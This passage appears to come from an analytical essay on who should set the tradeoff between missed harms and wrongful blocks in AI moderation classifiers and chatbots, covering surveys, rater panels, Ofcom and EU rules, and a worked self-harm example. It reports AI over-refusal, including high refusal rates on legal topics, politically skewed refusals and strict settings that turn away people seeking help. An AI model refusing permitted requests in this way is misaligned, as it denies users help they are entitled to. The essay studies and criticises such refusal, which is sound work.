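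People also support limits on fairly mild content. FIRE's essay describes a survey of 33 countries. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Few users probably knew how often chatbots were already refusing requests. In tests by the think tank behind the survey, chatbots refused more than 40% of 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics in 2024, and about 25% a year later.

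Users who have been refused an answer are less keen on caution. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) studied refusals by a system that doesn't know the answer and found that users may prefer a wrong answer to none. Refusing some questions also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. If people dislike refusals even when a wrong answer would hurt only themselves, their ratings are a poor guide to when a system should refuse in order to protect somebody else.

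How bad a false block is also depends on its form. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) had 480 participants judge five kinds of response, ranging from flat refusal to full compliance. One kind gives general information without actionable details or an explicit refusal. A survey that asks only about "blocking" does not distinguish between these kinds.

### Whose judgment decides what counts as a miss

Recall is measured against human labels, and people from different groups label posts differently. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

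When outsiders disagreed with members of the group a post was about, they more often called the post toxic than harmless, especially for posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. But with posts about Asian people, outsiders more often overlooked harm that Asian raters saw.

Some of the 27.5% is due to chance. If everyone in a population has a 30% chance of calling a borderline post toxic, two panels of three people drawn from it will reach different majority verdicts about a third of the time. But chance would not produce opposite patterns for different groups, and the differences in ratings were statistically significant.

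Existing moderation tools agreed with the group members' labels on only 63.6% of posts on average. About 40% of the posts are toxic, so a tool that flagged nothing would agree on about 60%.

The choice of raters matters more in some categories than in others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, simulated panels with different mixes of raters. It reports that South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that other raters had marked safe. Women flagged more images than men in every category.

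*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicit. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The system's owner then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts their votes and uses the median verdict.

Sixteen moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators, which was 74% white. Their juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators disagreed about. Some of these reversals may come from the new model rather than the new juries, because the model also predicted the original annotators' ratings better than the standard classifier did.

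An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of jury changes recall. A classifier flags 160 of 1,000 posts about a minority, and three juries label the same posts.

| | General public | Members of the minority | Jurors who object only to the plainest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts labeled harmful | 200 | 240 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 150 | 135 | 95 |
| Recall | 75% | 56% | 95% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 10 | 25 | 65 |

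The minority's jury clears 20 flagged posts in which members of the group use a slur among themselves, and adds 60 coded insults, only five of which the classifier had flagged. Recall drops by 19 points although the classifier hasn't changed. The classifier therefore meets a 70% recall floor under the first jury but not under the second.

The third jury shows how an owner could cheat. Plain abuse is the easiest to catch, so a jury that recognizes nothing else makes almost any classifier look good. False flags rise from 10 to 65, which would reveal the cheating, but only if the owner publishes them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and they want owners to disclose who is on the jury.

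If the owner also retrains on the minority's labels, the classifier's decisions would change as well as its measured error rates. It would learn to catch more coded insults and leave the reclaimed slurs alone, which could lower both error rates as the minority sees them.

Assigning panel seats by race or gender is still only a rough way to represent differences in how people judge safety. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's moral values and individual rating habits predicted their safety labels better than demographics did. Raters also do not always discount harm to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators of AI-generated images gave higher scores for harm to other people than for harm to themselves.

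### Panels that write rules

AI developers have also asked the public what their models should do. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The organizers picked principles by their votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this model did as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, but that the process is a form of majority rule.

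For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each one. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

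Neither exercise covered how often a model may fail. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged responses in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A public vote that chatbots should refuse to help with weapons is compatible with a recall of 60% or 99%, and with any amount of over-refusal. *C3AI* (2025) adds that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on such principles follows each one. These panels can help decide what belongs in a category, but they provide no evidence about floors or budgets.

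### Asking for the numbers

People find it hard to say how much worse one error is than the other, but fairly easy to choose between two sets of results. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proposed using such choices to work out which metric a person implicitly favors. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues first tested the method on people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022).

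Their ten participants saw pairs of cancer tests, each with its numbers of correct and incorrect results among 100 patients, and picked the one they would want their doctor to use. The tests differed only in their threshold. After every four choices, the program halved the range of thresholds the person might prefer, stopping when it was narrow enough. The rule that turns a cost ratio into a threshold, applied in reverse, then gives the person's cost ratio from their preferred threshold.

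The ten participants' choices implied that one missed cancer is as bad as 1.8 to 31 false alarms, with a median of about 6.5. On 15 further pairs, these ratios correctly predicted at least 87% of choices for nine participants and 73% for the tenth. When the researchers asked directly how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, nobody could answer with full confidence.

This method is promising but has had very little testing. The participants were all highly educated and aged 25 to 28, and the study did not compare the method with a simpler one. The method is also imprecise at high ratios. The search stopped once the range was about 0.03 wide, so the ratio of 31 could be anything from 20 to 63, and the method could hardly distinguish a ratio of 100 from one of 1,000. For grave harms, it should search over the ratio itself, in steps such as 10, 30, 100 and 300.

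A version for moderation could describe two systems that each handle 100,000 messages. The first misses 40 threats and blocks 300 harmless messages, and the second misses 20 threats and blocks 900 harmless messages. Someone who prefers the second thinks a missed threat is at least as bad as 30 wrongful blocks. If they switch to the first when the second's wrongful blocks rise to 2,300, they think a missed threat is as bad as somewhere between 30 and 100 wrongful blocks. Other pairs would hold wrongful blocks constant and trade missed threats against missed insults, a comparison no survey described here has made.

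Researchers should check the answers, given what happened in Finland. If someone says a missed threat is as bad as 50 missed insults, and a missed insult is as bad as two wrongful blocks, researchers can ask whether they also consider a missed threat as bad as about 100 wrongful blocks, as they should. Researchers can also change the number of threats caught and discard the results if the answers stay the same. They should recruit enough people who have received threats, and enough whose harmless posts a platform has removed, to report each group's answers separately.

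For weapons, most people can say how bad a death is compared with a blocked question, but they can't know how often a missed request leads to a death. Suppose people judge a death to be as bad as a million blocked questions, and experts estimate that one missed request in 10,000 leads to a death. A missed request is then as bad as 100 blocked questions. If the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, the resulting weights will too, however good the survey is.

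An operator may not need a precise weight. In the earlier example, C is the best of the three classifiers whenever a missed weapons request is more than 45 times as bad as a missed insult. A survey in which nearly everyone gave an answer above 45 would settle the choice, even if those answers ranged from 50 to 50,000.

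## Who sets the tradeoff now, who should, and by what procedure

Weights collected in a survey have no effect until someone adopts them, sets thresholds to match and checks the results. Today the company that trained the classifier does most of this, usually without stating any weights.

### Who decides now

A developer chooses the categories, the training data and a default threshold, and each choice affects recall before a customer has used the product. Customers who receive a score for each category can change the thresholds, but many small businesses lack the labeled traffic to do this well, so they often keep the default.

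OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gives customers more say because it classifies content under a policy they write. But a written policy defines what counts as a violation without setting how many the system may miss.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives some idea of how closely the model follows such policies. OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of items, and OpenAI's internal model, Safety Reasoner, on 52.2%. Average accuracy on the individual policies is higher than these figures. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, or about 93% if there were ten.

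Running costs reduce the customer's control. Safety Reasoner is slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what it examines. If a business copied this arrangement, its policy would apply only to the second stage. If the first stage passed on 80% of self-harm content, the system's recall on self-harm could not exceed 80%, however good the policy.

### What the law requires

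Legislators have taken some of these choices away from companies, mostly for child abuse material, terrorism and intimate images. Britain has gone furthest toward regulating detection itself. Under its Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice for online services. According to a government memorandum, *Shared EM to for Crisis Response Measures*, a company that follows every relevant measure in a code counts as compliant, and a company may instead use other measures if it can show that they work equally well.

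On 16 November 2026 the government laid changes to four codes before Parliament, along with a new code on detection technology. Either House has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The new code recommends that certain services use technology that can detect child abuse images nobody has identified before. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that this applies only to content users share publicly, and expects the rules to start in February 2027. Ofcom had also proposed automated detection of fraud and illegal suicide content, but it will consult on a broader range of harms next spring, according to its *Statement* (2026) on the changes.

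Smith (2025), a lawyer, objects in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures* that the 2025 proposals described a process for evaluating and configuring the technology but set no concrete parameters for its performance. Human rights law requires obligations that restrict speech to be clear and certain. Under the proposals, two platforms could both comply even if one missed four times as much as the other.

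Under a separate power, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism or child abuse content. A product has to meet minimum standards of accuracy to gain accreditation, and the government published these in September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) The May draft, in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), had these pass marks:

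| What the assessor scores | Minimum out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 80 |
| Each of 15 other objectives, such as dataset quality | 40 |
| Each of four principles (technical performance, fairness, robustness, maintainability) | 60 |
| Overall score, with weights of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% | 60 |

The 80 is a minimum score for the evidence in the application, not a minimum recall. The assessor gives each answer in the application five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and zero for evidence that is missing or misleading. The score is the share of possible points earned. A product with modest recall could earn full marks if its developer had tested it thoroughly and made a good case that it suits its purpose.

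Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) lists five sample questions on performance metrics. Passing takes 20 of 25 points, so a developer needs full marks on at least four questions. It could score zero on the first, which asks for the false-positive rate, and still pass with full marks on the rest. Ofcom may not allow this, since the questions are only illustrative and it calls that rate mandatory. A product that meets the minimum of 60 on each of the four scores that make up the overall score will also have a weighted average of at least 60, so the overall score can never fail a product by itself.

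The sample questions are better than the scoring. A developer gets full marks on the first question only with independent verification and a breakdown of false positives by content type and language, where relevant. Another question covers documents on how the developer trades precision against recall when setting thresholds for different content.

The European Union relies more on disclosure. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires all but the smallest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, assess their services' risks, including those to free expression and to children, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Act itself does not require error rates by harm category, so platforms can report averages. It also prohibits general monitoring obligations, and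 Smith notes that British and European law are therefore moving apart on detection. Some EU rules still lead platforms to screen posts before publication. *The digital prior restraints* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) treats such upload filters as a form of prior restraint, which calls for strong human rights safeguards.

American federal law requires online services to report child abuse material that they find, but not to look for it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person it shows. In Britain, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 18 May recommends automatic matching for such images as well. California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol against producing suicide and self-harm content and to refer users in crisis to help. From July 2027 they must also report how many referrals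 they made. This count does not measure the error rate, because it would rise if the system noticed more people in crisis, but also if it sent more students and novelists who were not in crisis to a hotline.

These laws specify which categories matter, what a company must disclose and how quickly it must act. None of them appears to set a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate, so the company chooses the tradeoff between missed cases and false positives.

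### Developers and their customers

Developers know the most about this tradeoff because they see attacks as they happen, and only they can say how many false flags each additional catch would add. But their incentives don't match the severity of the harms. Wrongful refusals annoy paying customers every day, while a missed weapons request would harm strangers, if anyone, and may never be traced to the company. In categories that newspapers are watching, a developer may instead block far too much to avoid a bad headline.

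Developers have published unflattering results without any law requiring it, as OpenAI did when it disclosed how many more images of Black children its classifier missed. Buyers could in principle reward this, but that is unlikely in the market for detecting new child abuse images, where Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five commercially available classifiers and describes few buyers and high switching costs. A developer's knowledge is a good reason to have it draw up the options ("at a 1% false-positive rate, recall is 80% for threats and 60% for weapons"), but does little to justify letting it pick one in private.

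The businesses that deploy these models know their users. A game for ten-year-olds, a forum for nurses and a tool for crime writers need different settings for the same classifier, and no developer can choose well for all three. But some errors hurt a business much more than others. The company that sells the crime-writing tool loses subscribers when the classifier blocks a murder scene, and loses nothing when the tool's output leads to someone outside the company being harmed. It is therefore reasonable to let businesses choose their own settings for profanity, but risky to let them do so for weapons.

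A minimum recall for weapons should come with the model or be set by law, and a business should be able to raise it but not lower it. Large businesses will probably take weapons seriously anyway to protect their reputations, but a small company that few people have heard of has less to lose and can use the same powerful model.

### Regulators

An elected legislature has a better claim than any company to decide how much risk strangers should bear, and a regulator can apply one rule to every competitor. But regulation is slow, and attackers can change their phrasing in an afternoon. Ofcom first published its proposals on detecting new abuse images in June 2025, and the rules will start about 20 months later if Parliament does not object.

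A regulator's slowness matters less if it sets a recall floor and lets the company choose the thresholds. A floor of 90% remains useful when attacks change, because the company must find out what changed and respond to keep meeting it. A rule that prescribed a threshold or a particular technology would be out of date before it took effect.

Censorship is a harder problem, because a government that can demand high recall on "extremism" also has a say in what counts as extremism. This influence can cross borders. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board tested models from several companies and found that they refused to write criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. The Board calls this "censorship by proxy". Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) contrasts this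 finding with a proposal by the US Federal Trade Commission, which is worried that AI companies secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers, a premise Calvert considers speculative. Either way, a regulator that judges ideological distortion will be tempted to judge it by its own government's ideology.

A legislature can limit the danger by setting recall floors only for narrowly defined categories with little political content, such as child abuse images. It should also cap false positives in the same rule, because a recall floor alone encourages overblocking, which is the form censorship would take here. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to include in its feeds as protected expression, so a US regulator would have trouble imposing floors for lawful speech.

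Regulators may also overlook burdens on other public authorities. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* describes about 2,300 cases in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia in 2024 in which prosecutors concluded that the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Hackers had taken over their accounts and posted abuse material, which automated detection flagged. A prosecutor had to read every referral before dropping it. Thirteen prosecutors do this work and complete roughly 11,600 investigations a year against identified suspects, so there was about one groundless referral for every five completed cases.

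The classifier may have made no mistakes in those 2,300 cases, since the images were abuse material even though the account holders were innocent. Precision measured on images does not measure the share of accused people who are guilty, and a law under which flags go to the police should require both figures. The article recommends that the law treat the detection of known and new material separately, with a credible validation plan before anyone deploys detection of new material.

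### People affected, and panels of the public

Targets of abuse recognize harm that other people miss. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, by CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against antisemitism online, describes an AI-generated Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust. The video used a juice-box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A team that had never seen the code would label the emoji harmless.

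Groups that organize around missed harm have less reason to count the harmless posts that are wrongly removed. The people who wrote those posts rarely know one another, and few bodies besides digital rights organizations speak for them. Affected groups can also want opposite things, as Israelis and Palestinians did over Meta's moderation in 2021. These are reasons to consult several groups, including people the system has wrongly blocked, and to give them the most influence over definitions and test items. If a targeted group alone set the severity weight for attacks on itself, every other group could fairly ask for the same power, and the weights would no longer be comparable.

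A panel of randomly chosen citizens has no cause to defend, but its members may answer with a general attitude instead of weighing the numbers, like the Finnish travelers whose views did not depend on how many criminals the software caught. A panel would probably do better if it met for several days, heard from victims and from people whom a system had blocked, and chose between concrete sets of results. This is a guess, because the AI developers' public exercises so far have asked what models should do and not how often they may fail.

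### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known independent body in this field is the Oversight Board, which Meta announced in 2018. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, it grew out of an acknowledgment within Meta that groups of executives should not make such consequential decisions alone. The Board says it is still the only body of its kind.

Critics usually start with the Board's funding. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board seeks public comments on hate speech moderation* (2024) notes that Meta funds the Board but that the Board operates independently. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. The July study's criticism of Meta's own models, among others, is some evidence that the funding has not silenced the Board.

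The Board's method limits its ability to measure error rates more than its funding does. A ruling on one post can establish that Meta drew a line in the wrong place, but even a hundred rulings can't establish that Meta misses 40% of threats, because the Board picks its cases for their importance and measuring an error rate requires a random sample. An article reposted by The Living Library argues that AI has so increased the volume and speed of moderation, and the number of languages involved, that the Board would need more members, or more research staff, regional advisers and faster procedures.

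The Board has started to use methods that suit the problem better. Its study of political refusals compared rates across many prompts, as an auditor would. In May 2026 it opened a consultation on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds, and in *Governing Chatbots for 13* (Oversight Board, 2026) it promises guidance for the whole industry. It has also consulted on using large language models in moderation, which is the closest any such body has come to considering this tradeoff.

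CyberWell answered that consultation in October. It accepts that language models could review more content, apply policies at scale, explain decisions better and free human moderators for difficult cases. It is concerned about coded language, violations in places such as usernames and audio, and lenient treatment of accounts with many followers. The last concern is a good one, because recall counts a missed post once whether ten people see it or ten million do. Meta already estimates what share of views are of violating content, so it could easily weight its misses by views.

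The consultation would be most useful if it led to a common format for reporting recall and false positives by category and language. The Board cannot make companies other than Meta adopt such a format, but regulators and large customers could.

### Splitting the decision

Setting the tradeoff involves at least five decisions that call for different kinds of authority, though much of the argument over who should decide assumes there is only one.

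| Question | Who should answer it | What keeps them honest |
|---|---|---|
| Which few categories need a legal floor, and how high? | Legislature or regulator | Consultation, courts, a matching cap on false positives |
| What are the other weights and limits? | Deploying business, within the floors | Publication |
| Which borderline items count as violations? | Business, with people from several affected groups | Disclosure of who labeled the test set |
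| Which model and thresholds meet the targets? | Developer and the business's engineers | Tests on items they have not seen |
| Did the system meet them? | Outside tester | Common methods, and a right to publish |

The second and last rows differ most from present practice. Businesses set limits now but seldom write them down, and the developer usually does the testing.

The division also separates a value judgment from a technical one. If a company tells its engineers to "minimize harm while keeping false positives reasonable", the engineer who picks the threshold decides how many missed threats to accept to avoid one wrongful block. If management instead sets weights and floors, the engineer only has to find a setting that meets them or report that none does. Someone has to take responsibility for the weights, and many companies have not reached that stage. techUK's *Ofcom publishes first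 post OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports that around two-thirds of the risk assessments Ofcom reviewed did not name a specific responsible person.

### What different checks can find

Each way of checking a system finds some errors and is nearly blind to others.

| Check | Missed harm | Wrongful blocks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Rarely | Yes | Only people who complain |
| User reports | Yes, in public posts | No | Private chats, willing audiences |
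| Tests by category at a stated false-positive rate | Yes | Yes | Only the phrasings in the test |
| Random samples of traffic | Poor for rare harms | Yes | Privacy, labeling cost |
| Audit of documents | Only if the company looked | Only if the company looked | Trusts the company's evidence |

Testing by category gives the most information for the effort involved. It needs a stated false-positive rate for each topic. There is more disagreement about how to build the test. In Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026), the National Crime Agency recommends an explicit ratio of illegal to harmless items, and Ofcom doubts that the ratio should be fixed. Testers can avoid most of this dispute because recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the ratio. They can measure recall on illegal items and the false-positive rate on a much larger set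 of harmless items, then calculate precision for whatever prevalence a platform has.

The same document records X's request that evaluation cover its own platform, not hypothetical services. Ofcom answers that it cannot know which service will use a product when accrediting it, and that it will consider compatibility tests before ordering a particular platform to adopt the product. Those compatibility tests ought to be routine, given how much a mammography AI's recall varied from one machine to another.

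MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom also decided against mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns. The legal concern is serious for child abuse images, which almost nobody may legally possess. To address it, Tech Policy Press suggests that a trusted organization, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, keep the images on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and get back results by type of content and demographic group. This is better than grading a developer's account of its own tests, and it would give buyers comparable figures for the first time.

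Publishing the results could show attackers which categories are weak. Tech Policy Press replies that cybersecurity experts mostly regard secrecy as poor protection by itself, because attackers find the weaknesses anyway. That argument is convincing for broad categories such as threats, but for one as narrow as a single type of weapon, an operator could reasonably give the figure to an auditor and publish only the result for the wider category.

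Companies may be even more reluctant to publish their severity weights, even though every threshold already implies one. A sentence such as "we treat one missed threat as equal to 30 wrongful blocks" would look cold in a headline and worse in court. Tech Policy Press identifies the penalty for going first as one reason performance data stay secret. A rule requiring all large companies to publish in the same month would remove that penalty.

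Appeals are the only check that offers a remedy to people who were wrongly penalized, and they matter most where the penalty is severe. The new British rules will require permanent bans for adults who share child abuse material, and Martin reports exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. Without exceptions, anyone could get an enemy banned by sending them an illegal picture. A low appeal rate is not evidence of a low error rate, especially in a category where the people affected may be too ashamed, frightened or ill to appeal.

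### Self-harm, from definition to review

Suppose the operator of a general-purpose chatbot applies this procedure to self-harm. According to Tech Policy Press, aggressive detection can put young people under surveillance when they look for support, while weak detection misses real crises.

The operator must first decide what counts as a violation. Ofcom (2023), in an implementation timetable last updated in July 2026, notes that encouraging or assisting serious self-harm became a priority offense in Britain in December 2025. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves has not encouraged or assisted anyone. So the operator treats requests for methods or encouragement as harmful, and descriptions of one's own distress as harmless but needing a good answer. Clinicians, bereaved relatives and people who have self-harmed help label borderline cases, such as a request for a short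 story with unusual detail.

Next, the engineers set out the options. In an invented example, 10,000 conversations touch on self-harm in a typical month, and the classifier has two workable thresholds.

| Conversations | Number | Flagged, strict | Flagged, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for methods or encouragement | 500 | 475 (95%) | 425 (85%) |
| Describing distress and wanting help | 2,500 | 750 (30%) | 250 (10%) |
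| Students, relatives, nurses, writers | 7,000 | 700 (10%) | 280 (4%) |

If the service also handles a million harmless conversations on other subjects and flags none of them for self-harm, its overall false-positive rate is 0.14% under the strict setting and 0.05% under the moderate one. Both settings would meet a service-wide false-positive limit of 1%, even though the strict one turns away nearly a third of the people asking for help.

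The value judgment comes next. Let a wrongful refusal to a student count as 1, a refusal to someone in distress as h, and a missed request for methods as m. The strict setting catches 50 more harmful requests, and it also refuses 500 more people in distress and 420 more of the others. It is better when

50m > 500h + 420,

or when m is greater than 10h + 8.4.

Suppose a panel sets m at 100. If refusing a person in distress is no worse than refusing a student, the strict setting wins, because it does so whenever m is above 18.4. If refusing the person in distress is 20 times as bad, the strict setting wins only if m is above 208, so the moderate setting is better. The answer changes when this ratio, h, is about 9, and most operators have never estimated h. Ordinary users' annoyance at refusals doesn't show how large it is. A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts and is refused may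 decide that nobody will listen and stop asking. Clinicians and people with that experience are the right ones to judge how much harm that does.

The panel also sets two limits. The system must catch at least 90% of requests for methods, and it may refuse at most 5% of people who want help. The strict setting fails the second limit and the moderate setting fails both. The engineers must therefore tell the panel that this classifier cannot meet both limits, whereas under a looser procedure an engineer might quietly relax one.

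The panel has several ways out. It can pay for a better classifier, accept a lower floor or change what happens after a flag. The last is the most promising for self-harm, because the operator's real aim is to withhold methods, and it can do that without ending the conversation. Suppose a flag now produces a careful reply, in which the chatbot gives no methods, responds to what the person wrote and offers a crisis line. If receiving this reply by mistake costs a person in distress 1 and anyone else 0.5, the strict setting is better whenever

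50m > 500 × 1 + 420 × 0.5 = 710,

or when m is above 14.2. At 100, the choice is no longer close. The 5% limit still applies to outright refusals, which should now be rare.

This works only if the careful reply addresses what the user said. A chatbot that recites a phone number and changes the subject has refused, even if the company calls it something else, so reviewers need to read a sample of replies and count such cases as refusals. More drastic responses, such as telling a parent or the police, need their own error figures.

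Then an outside tester checks the limits. The system may miss at most 12 of 200 requests for methods, all new to the developer, for the tester to be 95% confident that recall is above 90%. It may refuse at most four of 200 messages from people wanting help, for the same confidence that the refusal rate is below 5%. The messages should include several languages, teenagers' slang and requests in the form of fiction, with separate counts for each to show where the misses fall. The operator publishes both results, the panel's weights and the names of the organizations that advised it.

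Appeals will contribute little, because someone in crisis who has had a bad answer is unlikely to fill in a form. The operator can let users report an unhelpful reply with one tap, and can ask crisis lines what their callers say about chatbots. It can also have trained staff read a small random sample of flagged conversations with identifying details removed. Reading these conversations intrudes on people in distress, which is a reason to keep the sample small and tell users about it.

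The right threshold for this category is different on a social network than in a chatbot. Martin reports that the new British rules require services to keep suspected suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommendation feeds. A post flagged by mistake is hidden from a feed but remains available elsewhere on the site, so a low threshold does less harm than it would in a chatbot. It still does some harm, because many of the hidden posts will be by people describing how they recovered.

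The operator repeats the test every six months and after every change of model. Suppose the second test finds that recall on requests for methods has fallen to 84%, because users have learned to present them as research for a novel. Recall is now below the 90% floor, so the operator must act. It can retrain the classifier on the new phrasing, or lower the threshold and give careful replies to more real novelists. Suppose the engineers estimate that lowering the threshold means 40 extra careful replies for each additional catch. At 0.5 each, those replies total 20 against a benefit of 100, and the engineers can go ahead without reconvening the panel. At 400 replies for each catch, the total would be 200, and the panel would have to decide whether to keep the floor at 90%.
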